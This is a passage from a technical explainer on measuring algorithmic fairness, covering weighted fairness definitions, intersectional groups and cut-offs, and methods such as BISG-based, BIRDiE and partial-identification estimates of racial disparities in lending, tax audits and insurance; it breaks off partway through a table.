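Simpler criteria may still remove much of the dependence. *Fair Bubble Sort* (2026) used a criterion for rankings that covers only monotone dependence, meaning a steady rise or fall. On three datasets with large initial disparities, broader measures of dependence also fell substantially, though not to zero.

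### The size of a violation

Now suppose the bank approves 20% of the 20-year-olds, 40% of the 40-year-olds and 60% of the 60-year-olds. The table shows how much the starting point of the age scale affects the relative violation.

| Age scale | Values of S | Weighted rate | Relative violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years since birth | 20, 40, 60 | 0.467 | 16.7% |
| Years since age 20 | 0, 20, 40 | 0.533 | 33.3% |
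| Years above or below the mean | −20, 0, 20 | Undefined | Undefined |

In the last row, the memberships add up to zero, so the formula divides by zero. This can happen by accident, because analysts routinely centre numerical columns on their mean before training a neural network. Rounding may then leave a tiny sum instead of an exact zero, which makes the computed violation very large. Switching from years to months has no effect, because it multiplies both the numerator and the denominator by 12.

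Giuliani and colleagues use a measure that does not depend on the starting point. They divide the covariance by the variance of S, which gives the slope of the straight line that best fits approval against age. For all three scales above, the slope is 0.01, or one percentage point per year. For a 0/1 label, the slope equals the difference between the two groups' approval rates. But a slope has units, so a slope per year of age cannot be compared directly with a gap between women and men.

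Correlation has no units, but it doesn't measure the size of the effect. If everyone's score depends only on age, and the three scores are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, the correlation is 1. It is still 1 if the bank shrinks the gaps to a twentieth, with scores of 0.39, 0.40 and 0.41.

A compromise is to divide the covariance by the standard deviation of S alone. In the example, approval then rises by 16 percentage points per standard deviation of age. This figure doesn't depend on the starting point or unit of the age scale, but a bank whose applicants are closer together in age would get a smaller figure for the same slope.

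### Combined groups

Buyl and colleagues use an example with four people to show that a model can be fair on each attribute separately and still treat combined groups differently. The labels "Black" and "woman" are added here to make the example easier to follow.

| Person | Black | Woman | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0.3 |

The average score is 0.5 for Black people, 0.5 for women and 0.5 overall, so the model passes. But the Black woman and the man who is not Black score 0.7, while the Black man and the woman who is not Black score 0.3. (Buyl and colleagues print 0.3 for the person in neither group, but their data give 0.7.)

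This problem, which researchers call fairness gerrymandering, comes from checking each attribute separately. Fractional membership is not the cause, since every membership in the table is 0 or 1.

Coarse categories can hide disparities in a similar way. In *Machine Learning with Multitype Protected Attributes*, Lee, Antonio and colleagues (2025) trained a model on the COMPAS dataset of American defendants to predict reoffending. When they required fairness only between White people and everyone else, the gap between those two groups narrowed, but gaps remained between women and men and between the more detailed ethnic groups.

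Multiplying the two columns in the four-person example gives a new column that is 1 only for the Black woman. Its weighted score is 0.7, compared with 0.5 overall, so the model now fails. However, ten yes-or-no attributes have 1,024 combinations, and many of these would contain too few people for a reliable average. Multiplying can also give the wrong probability. Someone with a 0.5 probability of being Black and a 0.5 probability of being a woman has a 0.25 probability of being a Black woman only if race and sex are independent given the proxies.

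With a continuous attribute, there are too many combinations to list, so Lee and colleagues use distance covariance, which compares the distances between people's scores with the distances between their sensitive attributes. It is zero only if the scores are independent of all the attributes taken together, so it covers both combined groups and non-linear effects. Its drawback is that it uses every pair of people, and a batch of 4,096, the size Buyl and colleagues used, contains about 8.4 million pairs.

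Lee and colleagues also tried a variant called joint distance covariance. They warn that it may make training unstable when λ is large, because it penalises some dependence that arises from the sensitive attributes themselves and that no change to the model can remove.

### Scores and cut-offs

In the previous section's example of equal average scores, half of the first group scored 0.9 and half 0.3, while everyone in the second group scored 0.6. The bank's cut-off determines which group it favours.

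| Cut-off | First group approved | Second group approved |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 100% |
| 0.7 | 50% | 0% |

A small change in the cut-off can also affect whether demographic parity holds. *Fairness Metrics* (2020) gives an example in which the same calibrated scores satisfy it at a cut-off of 0.49 but not at 0.55.

Lohaus, Perrot and von Luxburg (2020) explain this algebraically in *Too Relaxed to Be Fair*. In the condition Σ (Sᵢ − S̄) hᵢ = 0, the multipliers Sᵢ − S̄ add up to zero, so adding the same amount to every score hᵢ doesn't affect the condition, but it can move many people across the cut-off.

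They also found that such conditions had less effect on more flexible models. When they trained a flexible model on 1,000 people from a census income dataset, tightening the fairness limit did not change the disparity in decisions. Their explanation is that a flexible model can satisfy the condition by changing a few people's scores a great deal, which leaves most decisions the same. The scores in these tests were unbounded. Fairret's scores are between 0 and 1, which leaves less room for such changes, but ABCFair's results for the KL projection show that a large disparity in decisions can remain.

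Lohaus and colleagues' solution, SearchFair, measures the disparity in the final decisions and adjusts λ until that disparity is close to zero. If the model favours one group at a low λ and the other at a high λ, and the disparity changes continuously in between, some intermediate λ must give zero disparity. They prove this continuity for models with a strongly convex training objective, which ordinary neural networks do not have. SearchFair brought the disparity close to zero on all six datasets they tried, using ten rounds of search and training a new model in each. But on the census income data, its model gave almost everyone the same decision, as did the other methods that achieved demographic parity. SearchFair also handles only one sensitive attribute with two groups.

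A stricter approach requires parity at every cut-off, so the groups must have the same distribution of scores. *Quantifying fairness and discrimination in predictive models* (2022) calls this "strong" demographic parity and distinguishes it from a "weak" version. Strong parity implies weak parity, but not vice versa. *A Canonical Data Transformation for Achieving Inter- and Within-group Fairness* (2023) measures departures from strong parity by averaging the gap in approval rates over all cut-offs from 0 to 1. For the two groups above, this average gap is 30 percentage points, although their average scores are equal. With fractional memberships, one could require zero covariance between S and approval at each of many cut-offs, but each cut-off adds a condition.

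### Starting from axioms

The weighted definition starts with a formula, and its properties follow from the algebra. *Evaluating AI Group Fairness* (Krasanakis and Papadopoulos, 2024) starts with general statements about fairness and derives formulas from them. It uses fuzzy logic, in which a statement can have any truth value from 0 to 1.

The statement that a person belongs to the group has truth value s, and the statement that discrimination exists has truth value e. Bias means that group membership occurs together with an imbalance that implies discrimination, and fairness is the negation of bias. Krasanakis and Papadopoulos prove that the truth value of bias is at most "s and e". The choice of logic determines how to calculate "and", and how to measure discrimination between two groups' rates. The last two columns below use approval rates of 0.4 and 0.6, and s = 0.5.

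| Logic | Value of "x and y" | Discrimination | e | Largest bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel | The smaller of x and y | 1 − lower rate, or 0 if the rates are equal | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Product | x × y | 1 − lower rate ÷ higher rate | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Łukasiewicz | x + y − 1, or 0 if that is negative | Difference between the rates | 0.20 | 0 |

Gödel logic has an awkward jump. Rates of 0.50 and 0.50 give no discrimination, while 0.50 and 0.51 give a value of 0.50. (Krasanakis and Papadopoulos omit the exception for equal rates from their formula, but it follows from their definition of implication.)

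In Łukasiewicz logic, bias is zero whenever the difference e is at most 1 − s, where s is the truth value of group membership. Tolerating a difference of 0.2 can therefore be interpreted as giving group membership a truth value of 0.8. In product logic, any tolerance needs an additional assumption.

Krasanakis and Papadopoulos want the people affected to help choose the logic and the truth values, for example through questionnaires. This makes explicit some choices built into the weighted definition, such as whether to compare rates by ratio or by difference.

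However, the approach does not replace the weighted definition, because s is not an individual's S. Krasanakis and Papadopoulos suggest that s could be constant for a whole group, and their worked example uses the chance of meeting one of its members. The two groups' rates have to come from a separate calculation. If memberships are fractional, an analyst could use the weighted formula for that calculation, but would still miss discrimination against people who enter 50% as their membership.

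Axioms can also produce poor definitions. In the worked hiring example, Krasanakis and Papadopoulos added a business-necessity clause and found that it made the system count as perfectly fair no matter how much discrimination there was. That example used invented questionnaire answers, so it is not yet clear how well the method works with real people.

### Summary of properties

| Property of the weighted definition | Does it hold? | Possible repair | Cost of the repair |
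|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the usual definition for 0/1 labels | Yes, with one column per group | | |
| Holds when S is constant | Yes | | |
| Holds when S has no linear influence | Yes | | |
| Is linear in f | For demographic parity and equal opportunity | Fix the common value for predictive parity | Restricts the model more than fairness requires |
| Equality between groups implies equality with the overall value | If each person's memberships add up to one | Add the missing groups | Needs more data |
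| Detects non-linear effects | No | Add S² and higher powers | Lower accuracy and more overfitting |
| Gives a stable size of violation | No | Use the slope, or the effect per standard deviation | Depends on the units or the spread of S |
| Covers combined groups | No | Add product columns or use distance covariance | Very small groups, or a calculation over every pair |
| Parity of scores ensures parity of decisions | No | Adjust λ using the decisions, or require parity at every cut-off | Repeated training, or many more conditions |

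## Does fairness with respect to a probability imply fairness between the true groups?

Suppose a bank wants to know whether it approves Black applicants at the same rate as everyone else. If it has the probability p = P(A = 1 | Z) that each applicant is Black given their surname and address Z, it can check whether its approvals have zero covariance with p. The bank can answer its question this way under some conditions, which mostly concern how it treats Black and other applicants who share a surname and address.

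### Three ways to estimate the gap

Let D be the true gap, the approval rate of Black applicants minus that of everyone else:

D = P(f = 1 | A = 1) − P(f = 1 | A = 0)

With the thresholded estimator, the analyst picks a cut-off q of at least 0.5, labels an applicant Black if their probability p of being Black exceeds q and non-Black if 1 − p exceeds q, drops everyone else, and compares the approval rates of the two labelled groups. A common variant gives everyone their most likely label.

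Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness Under Unawareness*, proposed a weighted estimator, which keeps everyone and counts each person partly towards both groups:

Σ p f ÷ Σ p − Σ (1 − p) f ÷ Σ (1 − p)

This is the weighted approval rate for S = p minus the weighted rate for its complement.

The linear estimator is the slope of the straight line that best fits approvals against p. This slope is the line's predicted difference in approval rate between people who are certainly Black (p = 1) and people who are certainly not (p = 0).

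If p is calibrated and there are many applicants, all of these quantities reduce to covariances and variances (written Var):

D = Cov(A, f) ÷ Var(A)

weighted = Cov(p, f) ÷ Var(A)

linear = Cov(p, f) ÷ Var(p)

The weighted estimate therefore equals the linear estimate times Var(p) ÷ Var(A). This ratio of variances is 0 when p is the same for everyone and 1 when every p is 0 or 1. It also equals the average p of Black applicants minus the average p of everyone else. So unless the proxies identify race perfectly, the weighted estimate is closer to zero than the linear one, or both are zero.

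### The error in each estimate

To find the weighted estimator's error, sort applicants into sets with identical proxies Z. The covariance between race and approval splits into a part between these sets and an average part within them. Between sets, only the average of A matters, and that average is p. So

Cov(A, f) = Cov(p, f) + E[Cov(A, f | Z)]

Dividing by Var(A) and rearranging gives

weighted = D − E[Cov(A, f | Z)] ÷ Var(A)

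Chen and colleagues proved this result for each group's approval rate separately. The error depends only on the covariance between race and approval among people with the same proxies. If Black applicants are approved less often than others with the same surname and address, this covariance is negative, and the weighted estimate overstates Black applicants' approval rate.

For the linear estimator, sort applicants by true group instead. Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, show that

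linear = D + E[Cov(p, f | A)] ÷ Var(p)

Here the error depends on whether approval varies with p among people of the same race. Approval would vary this way if, for example, Black applicants in mostly Black neighbourhoods had lower incomes than Black applicants elsewhere.

The thresholded estimator has two sources of error. Among the people with a given label, let w be the share who do not belong to the group. Among the group's true members, let m be the share who do not get the label. Then the error in the group's approval rate is

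w × (rate of the wrongly labelled − rate of the correctly labelled) − m × (rate of the missed members − rate of the correctly labelled)

Chen and colleagues write the same quantity as a sum of three terms. If the proxy is an address, the first bracket mostly compares neighbours of different races, and the second compares members of one race who live in different places. The two brackets can reinforce or cancel each other, so the direction of the error is hard to predict.

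### Two neighbourhoods

Chen and colleagues illustrate these errors with two neighbourhoods of 100 applicants each. The richer one has 30 applicants from the disadvantaged group, here called Black, and the poorer one has 70. Address is the only proxy, so p is 0.3 in the richer neighbourhood and 0.7 in the poorer one. A cut-off of 0.5 therefore labels everyone in the richer neighbourhood non-Black and everyone in the poorer one Black.

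The first two policies in the table are theirs, and the other three use the same neighbourhoods. All gaps are in percentage points and favour the non-Black applicants.

| Policy | True gap | Thresholded | Weighted | Linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Approve everyone in the richer neighbourhood and nobody in the poorer one | 40 | 100 | 40 | 250 |
| 2. Richer: approve 80% of Black and 70% of other applicants. Poorer: 30% and 20% | 10 | 46 | 18.4 | 115 |
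| 3. Richer: approve 70% of Black and 80% of other applicants. Poorer: 20% and 30% | 30 | 54 | 21.6 | 135 |
| 4. Approve 30% of Black and 70% of other applicants in both | 40 | 16 | 6.4 | 40 |
| 5. Richer: approve 22% of Black and 62% of other applicants. Poorer: 38% and 78% | 33.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under policy 1, race makes no difference between neighbours, so the weighted estimate is exact. Thresholding gives a gap of 100 points because it counts the 30 approved Black applicants as non-Black and the 30 refused non-Black applicants as Black. The linear estimate is impossible because a line through approval rates of 100% at p = 0.3 and 0% at p = 0.7 predicts rates of 175% for non-Black applicants and −75% for Black applicants.

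The weighted estimate is too large under policy 2, which favours Black applicants over their neighbours, and too small under policy 3, which does the opposite. Under policy 4, approval depends on race alone, so the linear estimate is exact and the weighted estimate is less than a sixth of the true gap.

Policies 1 and 4 have the same true gap, but their weighted estimates are 40 and 6.4. The bank cannot correct the weighted estimates by multiplying them all by the same number, because the right multiplier depends on how the gap arises.

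### When zero covariance means equal rates

Conditional independence is the assumption that decisions are unrelated to the true group among people with the same proxy values. It implies that E[Cov(A, f | Z)] is zero, so Cov(A, f) = Cov(p, f). Approvals therefore have zero covariance with p exactly when the bank approves both true groups at the same rate.

So a linear test that is too weak for a degree of membership is the right test for a probability. The earlier age example had approval rates of 20%, 80% and 20% at three ages, which gave zero covariance but treated the middle group very differently. Suppose the same three rates apply to equal numbers of applicants with p of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. Under conditional independence, the approval rate among Black applicants is

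(0.2 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2) ÷ 1.5 = 0.4

The rate among everyone else is also 0.4. People aged 40 are a distinct age group that the bank may treat unfairly, whereas people with p = 0.5 are a mixture of the two groups being compared. Their high approval rate doesn't matter for demographic parity, since both groups benefit from it equally.

Zero covariance also implies equal rates under a different assumption, that approvals are unrelated to the proxies among people of the same race. The linear estimate is then exact, and it is zero whenever the weighted estimate is. The choice of assumption therefore greatly affects the estimated size of a gap, but not whether an estimate of zero is believable.

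Under Policy 5, neither assumption holds. The bank approves exactly half the applicants in each neighbourhood, perhaps because it has set a lending target for both, but within each neighbourhood the approval rate is 40 percentage points higher for non-Black applicants than for Black applicants. Approval therefore has zero covariance with p, and all three estimates are zero, although the true gap is 33.6 points.

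### Which decisions meet the condition?

Conditional independence always holds when a model makes the decision and Z includes every input the model uses. People with the same Z then have the same inputs and get the same decision, whatever their race. Z may also include variables the model ignores, such as surname. Chen and colleagues checked this by simulating loan approvals that depended only on an applicant's income bracket. The weighted estimator was unbiased when the probabilities of race were also based on income bracket.

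The weighted estimate of the disparity can be wrong even if the model does not use race. A lending model typically uses income, debts and payment history, whereas BISG uses only surname and address. If Black applicants have lower incomes than other applicants with the same surname and address, the model will approve them less often, and the estimate will be too small. To correct this, the bank would need the probability that an applicant is Black given all five variables, which census tables do not provide.

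American tax audits are an example. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) does not record race, and it uses software to select many of its audits. Elzayn and colleagues estimated p from names and addresses, then matched about 2.5 million tax records to North Carolina voter files, which contain self-reported race. Among taxpayers with similar p, the IRS audited Black taxpayers more often than others. Elzayn and colleagues suggest household structure as one reason, because marriage rates differ by race and unmarried people who claim a tax credit for low earners may face a higher risk of audit. Among taxpayers of the same race, audits also became more common as p rose. Both assumptions therefore failed, and the errors were in opposite directions, so the true gap lies between the weighted and linear estimates.

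Human decisions meet the condition only in special cases. In an example from McCartan and colleagues, a manager reads job applications on paper, and the condition holds if Z includes everything the manager saw. It is much less likely to hold for a loan officer who meets applicants in person and can see things the file leaves out.

The probabilities also have to be calibrated, although some miscalibration doesn't affect the zero-covariance test. If every p were too close to the average by the same proportion, the covariance would shrink, but zero would still be zero. Errors that vary with the decision are more serious. For example, BISG mislabels Black people most often in wealthy areas, where approvals are also likely to be more common. Such errors can produce a covariance when there is no gap between the true groups, or remove the covariance when there is a gap. Elzayn and colleagues show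 that when some true labels are available, a simple linear correction to p can remove much of the resulting bias.

### Standards that involve the outcome

Equal opportunity covers only people who would repay, which adds a difficulty even when a model makes every decision. People with identical inputs get identical decisions, but not all of them would repay, and the repayment rate among them may differ by race.

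Suppose the bank uses policy 1, and these applicants would repay:

| | Richer neighbourhood | Poorer neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|
| Black applicants who would repay | 27 of 30 | 28 of 70 |
| Other applicants who would repay | 63 of 70 | 24 of 30 |

The bank approves 27 of the 55 Black applicants who would repay (49%) and 63 of the 87 others who would repay (72%), a gap of 23 points. With p still at 0.3 and 0.7, the weighted estimate of the gap is 38 points. The estimate is too high because 70% of all applicants in the poorer neighbourhood are Black, but only 54% of those who would repay are (28 of 52). With p set to 0.30 and 0.54, the estimate is exact.

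Elzayn, Black and colleagues (2023) prove the general version in *Estimating and Implementing Conventional Fairness Metrics with Probabilistic Protected Features*. Both error formulas carry over to equal opportunity and to false positive rates if every quantity, including p, refers to the people the standard covers. For equal opportunity, p becomes P(A = 1 | Z, Y = 1). BISG gives the racial make-up of people with a certain name and address, which may differ from that of the people in this group who would repay a loan. A bank would need race labels for some borrowers to estimate the difference.

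### A proxy with no information

When p is the same for everyone, every model passes, even one that refuses every Black applicant. The earlier bank, whose applicants all had S = 0.5, was an example. The linear estimator at least fails visibly in this case, because it divides zero by zero.

When Z contains no information about race, the equivalence between zero covariance and equal rates still holds, but it is of no use, because assuming that decisions are unrelated to race given Z amounts to assuming that there is no disparity.

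Weak proxies cause a milder version of the same problem. If the bank in the two-neighbourhood example approved every non-Black applicant and refused every Black one, the true gap would be 100 points and the weighted estimate would be 16. No policy in that example could produce a weighted estimate above 40. A bank could therefore make its results look better by switching to a less informative classifier, and a model trained with a covariance penalty would be penalised less for the same disparity.

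The ratio Var(p) ÷ Var(A) measures how informative the proxy is. The bank can calculate it without true labels, because for calibrated probabilities Var(A) is the average of p times one minus that average. In the two neighbourhoods the ratio is 0.04 ÷ 0.25 = 0.16. When the ratio is low, a weighted estimate near zero is weak evidence of fairness, and the linear estimate is unstable because dividing by a small variance magnifies random variation and any error in the assumptions.

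### Evidence from mortgages and insurance

Before 2019, studies of mortgage data had found that BISG labels tended to overstate racial disparities, but nobody had explained why. Chen and colleagues examined about 17 million American mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012 that included the applicant's self-reported race. The public records omit surnames, so they used the racial make-up of each applicant's census tract as the proxy for race.

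Thresholding estimated the White approval rate accurately but put the Black and Hispanic rates too low, so it overstated both groups' gaps with White applicants. As in policy 1, the main reason was that Black and Hispanic applicants in tracts where their own group predominates had lower approval rates than those who lived elsewhere, and thresholding leaves out or mislabels many of those who lived elsewhere.

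Raising the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.9 increased the share of applicants without a label from 6.5% to 63% and made the overstatement worse. At 0.5, two errors in opposite directions partly cancelled, but Chen and colleagues warn that they may not cancel in other data, so the smaller overstatement does not make 0.5 a good cut-off.

The weighted estimator understated the same gaps. Most people in the data lived in tracts where White applicants had a higher approval rate than their Black or Hispanic neighbours, as in policy 3. Asian and Pacific Islander applicants live in more mixed areas and have incomes closer to those of White applicants. For them, the weighted estimate was only slightly too small, while thresholding could err in either direction.

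Thresholding can also overstate a gap in prices that follow a known formula. In *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026) used only postal code, age and gender to assign car insurance premiums to about 1.85 million North Carolina voters. Black voters faced premiums $2.66 a month higher than White voters when race was self-reported. When Xin and colleagues instead gave each voter the most likely race based on name and postal code, the gap rose to $3.42.

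Mixing the groups together would by itself have reduced the gap to $1.71, because many of the people labelled "Black" were White. But the errors also varied with geography, which more than offset the reduction. For Hispanic and Asian voters, the labels made the gap slightly too small, so the same method erred in different directions for different groups in the same data. Even after controlling for local income, poverty and unemployment, the Black–White gap was $1.74 by self-report and $2.27 with labels.

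### Comparing surnames within a neighbourhood

Neither assumption is very plausible for a bank's decisions. Race can matter among people with the same surname and address, and address can matter among people of the same race. McCartan and colleagues proposed a weaker version of the second assumption, in which the outcome can depend in any way on race, location and other recorded characteristics, but not on surname once those are known. For instance, Black applicants in the same tract should have the same approval rate whether they are called Smith or Thomas.

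This makes it possible to work out each race's approval rate from differences between surnames. Suppose that in one tract, applicants with one surname have p = 0.8 and an approval rate of 44%, and applicants with another have p = 0.2 and an approval rate of 56%. Write b for the approval rate of Black applicants in the tract and w for that of everyone else. Then

0.8 b + 0.2 w = 0.44

0.2 b + 0.8 w = 0.56

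The solution is b = 0.40 and w = 0.60, a gap of 20 points. If the surnames are equally common, the weighted estimate for this tract is only 7.2 points. Having many surnames helps, because each one adds an equation while the number of unknowns stays at one per racial group. The final step averages b over all tracts, weighted by the number of Black applicants in each, and averages w over all tracts, weighted by the number of other applicants.

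Solving such equations directly amounts to using the linear estimator inside each location, which can produce rates below 0 or above 1 when there are few applicants per surname. McCartan and colleagues therefore built a statistical model called Bayesian Instrumental Regression for Disparity Estimation (BIRDiE), which keeps all rates between 0 and 1. It is "instrumental" because it uses surname as an instrument, a variable that is related to race but affects the outcome only through race.

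BIRDiE starts with BISG probabilities and a rough estimate of each group's rates, then repeats two steps until the estimates converge. It revises each person's probability using that person's outcome, then recalculates the group rates from the revised probabilities. In the tract above, an approved applicant's p would fall from 0.5 to 0.4, because approval is less common among Black applicants there. Conditioning p on the decision makes the decision part of Z, so people with the same Z have the same decision and the weighted estimator's error disappears. Applying the weighted estimator to BIRDiE's final probabilities gives the same answer as BIRDiE.

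McCartan and colleagues tested the method on a million North Carolina voters, using party registration as the outcome. The share registered as Democrats was 54.6 percentage points higher among Black voters than among White voters.

| Method | Estimated gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Weighted | 24.1 |
| Thresholded (most likely label) | 32.5 |
| BIRDiE, each location separate | 47.9 |
| BIRDiE, locations sharing information | 48.5 |

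Thresholding understated this gap, but had overstated the gaps in mortgage approval. Party registration differs by race even among neighbours, so it is more like policy 4 than policy 1. Across all parties and racial groups, BIRDiE's total error was about a third of thresholding's and a quarter of the weighted estimator's. The gains were mostly for Black and White voters. For Hispanic, Asian and Native American voters, all the methods had fairly small errors. More precise addresses made little difference to any of the methods.

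The test is less informative about lending, because nobody assigns voters a party based on their surname and the data had no equivalent of a credit score. BIRDiE still missed about six points of the gap.

### Objections to the surname assumption

McCartan and colleagues name several situations in which their assumption fails. An employer or lender may discriminate against certain names, and political campaigns may choose whom to contact by surname. The assumption can also fail when racial categories are broad, since a surname can indicate whether an Asian applicant's family came from India or Vietnam, and outcomes may differ between the two. If a decision-maker reacts to the name and address alone, the weighted estimator is right and BIRDiE is wrong.

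They checked the voter data by sorting surnames into nine groups by likely origin. After accounting for race and location, party registration was still related to surname group, but most correlations were around 0.01. Adding the surname groups to the model changed its estimated registration rates by 1 percentage point on average and by 3.6 points at most. This check cannot detect differences within the nine groups.

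The tax study by Elzayn and colleagues raises a further doubt about BIRDiE, the method in McCartan's paper. It cites research in which Black Americans with more distinctively Black names had lower socioeconomic status. If income affects the outcome, surname and outcome could then be related even among people of the same race. The study also found that audits became more common as p rose among people of the same race, which fits this concern but does not test BIRDiE directly. The study's probabilities also used first names, which parents choose, and part of the pattern could come from location, which BIRDiE takes into account.

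*Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (Fisher, Lesnik and Schäfer, 2025) offers a simpler method. It applies the linear estimator to all applicants at once, but needs the stronger assumption that neither surname nor location matters among people of the same race. The paper discusses an earlier simulation by Pace in which the linear estimator was accurate when a lender charged fees by race but materially biased when fees depended on neighbourhood income. Its remedy is to calculate p from surname alone, which makes the estimates less precise. The remedy also works only if surnames are unrelated to location within each race, which is not always true, as the Korean surnames of Fort Lee show.

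In a partly simulated test on Los Angeles mortgage data, the typical error in the ratio of Black to White approval rates was 2.2 percentage points with their approach and 10.6 with the weighted estimator. Their approach also used racial proportions adjusted for applicants' income, while the weighted estimator used the standard ones, so not all of the improvement came from their estimator. The three work at Stratyfy, a vendor in this field.

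Kwegyir-Aggrey, Durvasula and colleagues (2024), in *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved*, also include the outcome in the race probabilities, but learn how the outcome relates to race from a sample of people whose race is known. One of their two methods combines that sample with census counts for each area, and uses only the census where the sample has nobody. It still assumes that surname is unrelated to outcome and location within each race. The other method feeds the BISG probability, the outcome and further variables into a machine-learning model, which avoids assuming a particular formula but depends more on the labelled sample.

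Without any true labels, a bank cannot tell which assumption fits its own decisions. For the North Carolina voters, the same names, addresses and party registrations gave a gap of 24.1 points under one assumption and 48.5 points under another. We can tell which was closer only because the file also included self-reported race.

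## What can be concluded when few or no true labels are available?

A bank that cannot tell which assumption fits its decisions can make no assumption and report the full range of gaps consistent with its data. Statisticians call this partial identification. The range is often too wide to be useful, but true labels for as few as 1% of applicants can sometimes narrow it greatly.

### Two datasets that cannot be joined

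*Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (Kallus, Mao and Zhou, 2019) treats missing labels as a problem of combining two datasets. A bank's file links proxies, such as surname and address, to decisions. A second dataset, such as the census, links the same proxies to race. Neither dataset contains both race and decisions, and the bank cannot match individuals across them because they have no common identifier.

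Take the richer neighbourhood under policy 2 in the two-neighbourhood example. The census shows that 30 of the 100 applicants are Black, and the bank's file shows that it approved 73. If x is the number of Black applicants it approved, subtraction gives the other entries:

| | Black | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | x | 73 − x | 73 |
| Refused | 30 − x | x − 3 | 27 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

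No entry can be negative, so x lies between 3 and 30. Every whole number in that range is consistent with both datasets. A larger sample would not help, because it would only make the totals more precise. The true value of x is 24, but the bank cannot find this out.

The same reasoning works for any set of people with the same proxies. Write m for their approval rate, P(f = 1 | Z). The share who are both Black and approved must satisfy

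max(0, m + p − 1) ≤ P(A = 1, f = 1 | Z) ≤ min(m, p)

These are the Fréchet–Hoeffding inequalities. The share cannot exceed either m or p, and if m and p add up to more than 1, the two sets of people must overlap.

In the poorer neighbourhood, 70 of the 100 applicants are Black and the bank approved 27, so between 0 and 27 of those approved are Black. Across both neighbourhoods, the bank approved between 3 and 57 of its 100 Black applicants. It approved 100 people in all, so it approved between 43 and 97 of the 100 non-Black applicants. The true gap in favour of non-Black applicants is 10 points, but from these figures it could be as high as 97 − 3 = 94 points or as low as 43 − 57 = −14 points, which would favour Black applicants.

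Kallus and colleagues prove that such bounds are sharp, meaning that the gaps consistent with the data are exactly those within the bounds. The weighted estimate of 18.4 points is one value in this range. It follows from assuming conditional independence, which here means that Black applicants make up 30% of the 73 approvals in the richer neighbourhood and 70% of the 27 in the poorer one.

Under policy 1, the bank approves everyone in the richer neighbourhood and nobody in the poorer one. All 30 Black applicants and all 70 others in the richer neighbourhood therefore get loans, and the gap is exactly 40 points. In general, the data determine the gap only if, for practically everyone, the proxies determine either race or the decision.

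Rearranging the inequalities gives the width of the range:

width = E[min(m, 1 − m, p, 1 − p)] ÷ Var(A)

Under policy 2, the smallest of the four numbers is 0.27 in both neighbourhoods and Var(A) is 0.25, so the width is 0.27 ÷ 0.25 = 1.08, or 108 points. Small groups are especially difficult to assess because Var(A) is small. If 10% of applicants are Black, the proxies contain no information about race, and the bank approves 80% of applicants, then the width is 0.1 ÷ 0.09, or 111 points.

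Knowing the decision is not enough to measure equal opportunity. Under policy 1, suppose the bank knew that 90 of the 100 applicants in the richer neighbourhood and 52 of the 100 in the poorer one would repay, but not how many of those who would repay are Black. The gap in approval rates among people who would repay could be anything from 9 to 72 percentage points. In the earlier version of this example, the true gap was 23 points.

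All these ranges assume that p is correct for the bank's applicants. If the race probabilities are miscalibrated, the true gap can fall outside the range.

### Mortgages and warfarin

Kallus and colleagues tested the bounds on the same public mortgage records that Chen and colleagues had used. Their sample contained 14,903 applications by White, Black, and Asian and Pacific Islander applicants with incomes of up to $100,000. They used county, income, or both as proxies.

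The ranges comparing each group with everyone else all contained the true gap, but they were wide and all included zero. Sampling error was small compared with the width of the ranges. County predicted race better than income did, and adding income to county barely narrowed the ranges. None of the proxies predicted approval well. Surnames, which the records omit, would probably have narrowed the ranges.

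A smoothness assumption can narrow the range further. It limits how much the probability of being Black can differ between people with similar proxy values and the same decision, such as two approved applicants with incomes of $50,000 and $51,000. Kallus and colleagues used the strictest limit that the data did not contradict, although the two datasets cannot confirm that any such limit holds. With income as the only proxy, they could then conclude that White applicants had either a higher approval rate than Black applicants or about the same rate. They could not determine the size of any gap, or the direction of the gap between White applicants and Asian and Pacific Islander applicants.

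Results were better for warfarin, a blood thinner whose correct dose varies greatly between patients. Using records of 4,891 White, Black and Asian patients, Kallus and colleagues built a model that recommended a high or low dose. They measured how often it recommended a high dose to patients who needed one, which is the rate that equal opportunity compares across groups. The proxies for race were variants of two genes, current medications, or both.

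With the genes as proxies, the range showed that the model identified the need for a high dose less often in Asian patients than in others. With medications added, the range also showed that the model identified this need more often in Black patients than in others. No set of proxies showed the direction of the gap between White and Black patients.

The genes worked well because they are related to race, help predict the correct dose, and are inputs to the model. A lender would find this hard to replicate, because census tables do not relate most of its model's inputs to race.

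*Beyond Internal Data* (Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to get a single estimate from such a range. In its example, a bank knows applicants' savings and occupation, and the census relates occupation to ethnicity. The method lists thousands of joint distributions that fit both datasets, calculates the gap for each, and takes the average.

They simulated 25,000 audits with three yes-or-no variables. The range always contained the true gap, and the estimates had almost no bias on average, but individual errors had a spread of about 15 points. The bias was low because the simulation drew the true distributions at random without favouring either group. Real lending may well favour one, so there is no particular reason to expect the true gap to lie in the middle of the range. The method also becomes much slower with each added variable.

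### Checking two signs with a few labels

Suppose the bank has true labels for a small share of its applicants, perhaps from a survey. In their work on probabilistic protected features, Elzayn and colleagues use such labels to check the signs of two covariances:

- the covariance between race and approval among people with the same p, which determines the error of the weighted estimate
- the covariance between p and approval among people of the same race, which determines the error of the linear estimate

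If both are positive on average, or both negative, the two estimates err in opposite directions, so the true gap lies between them. The weighted estimate, which is closer to zero, gives the smallest possible gap, and the linear estimate gives the largest.

The table applies this to the five policies from the previous section. Positive gaps favour non-Black applicants.

| Policy | True gap | Range from the data alone | Weighted to linear estimate | Same sign? |
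|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 40 | 40 to 250 | First covariance is zero |
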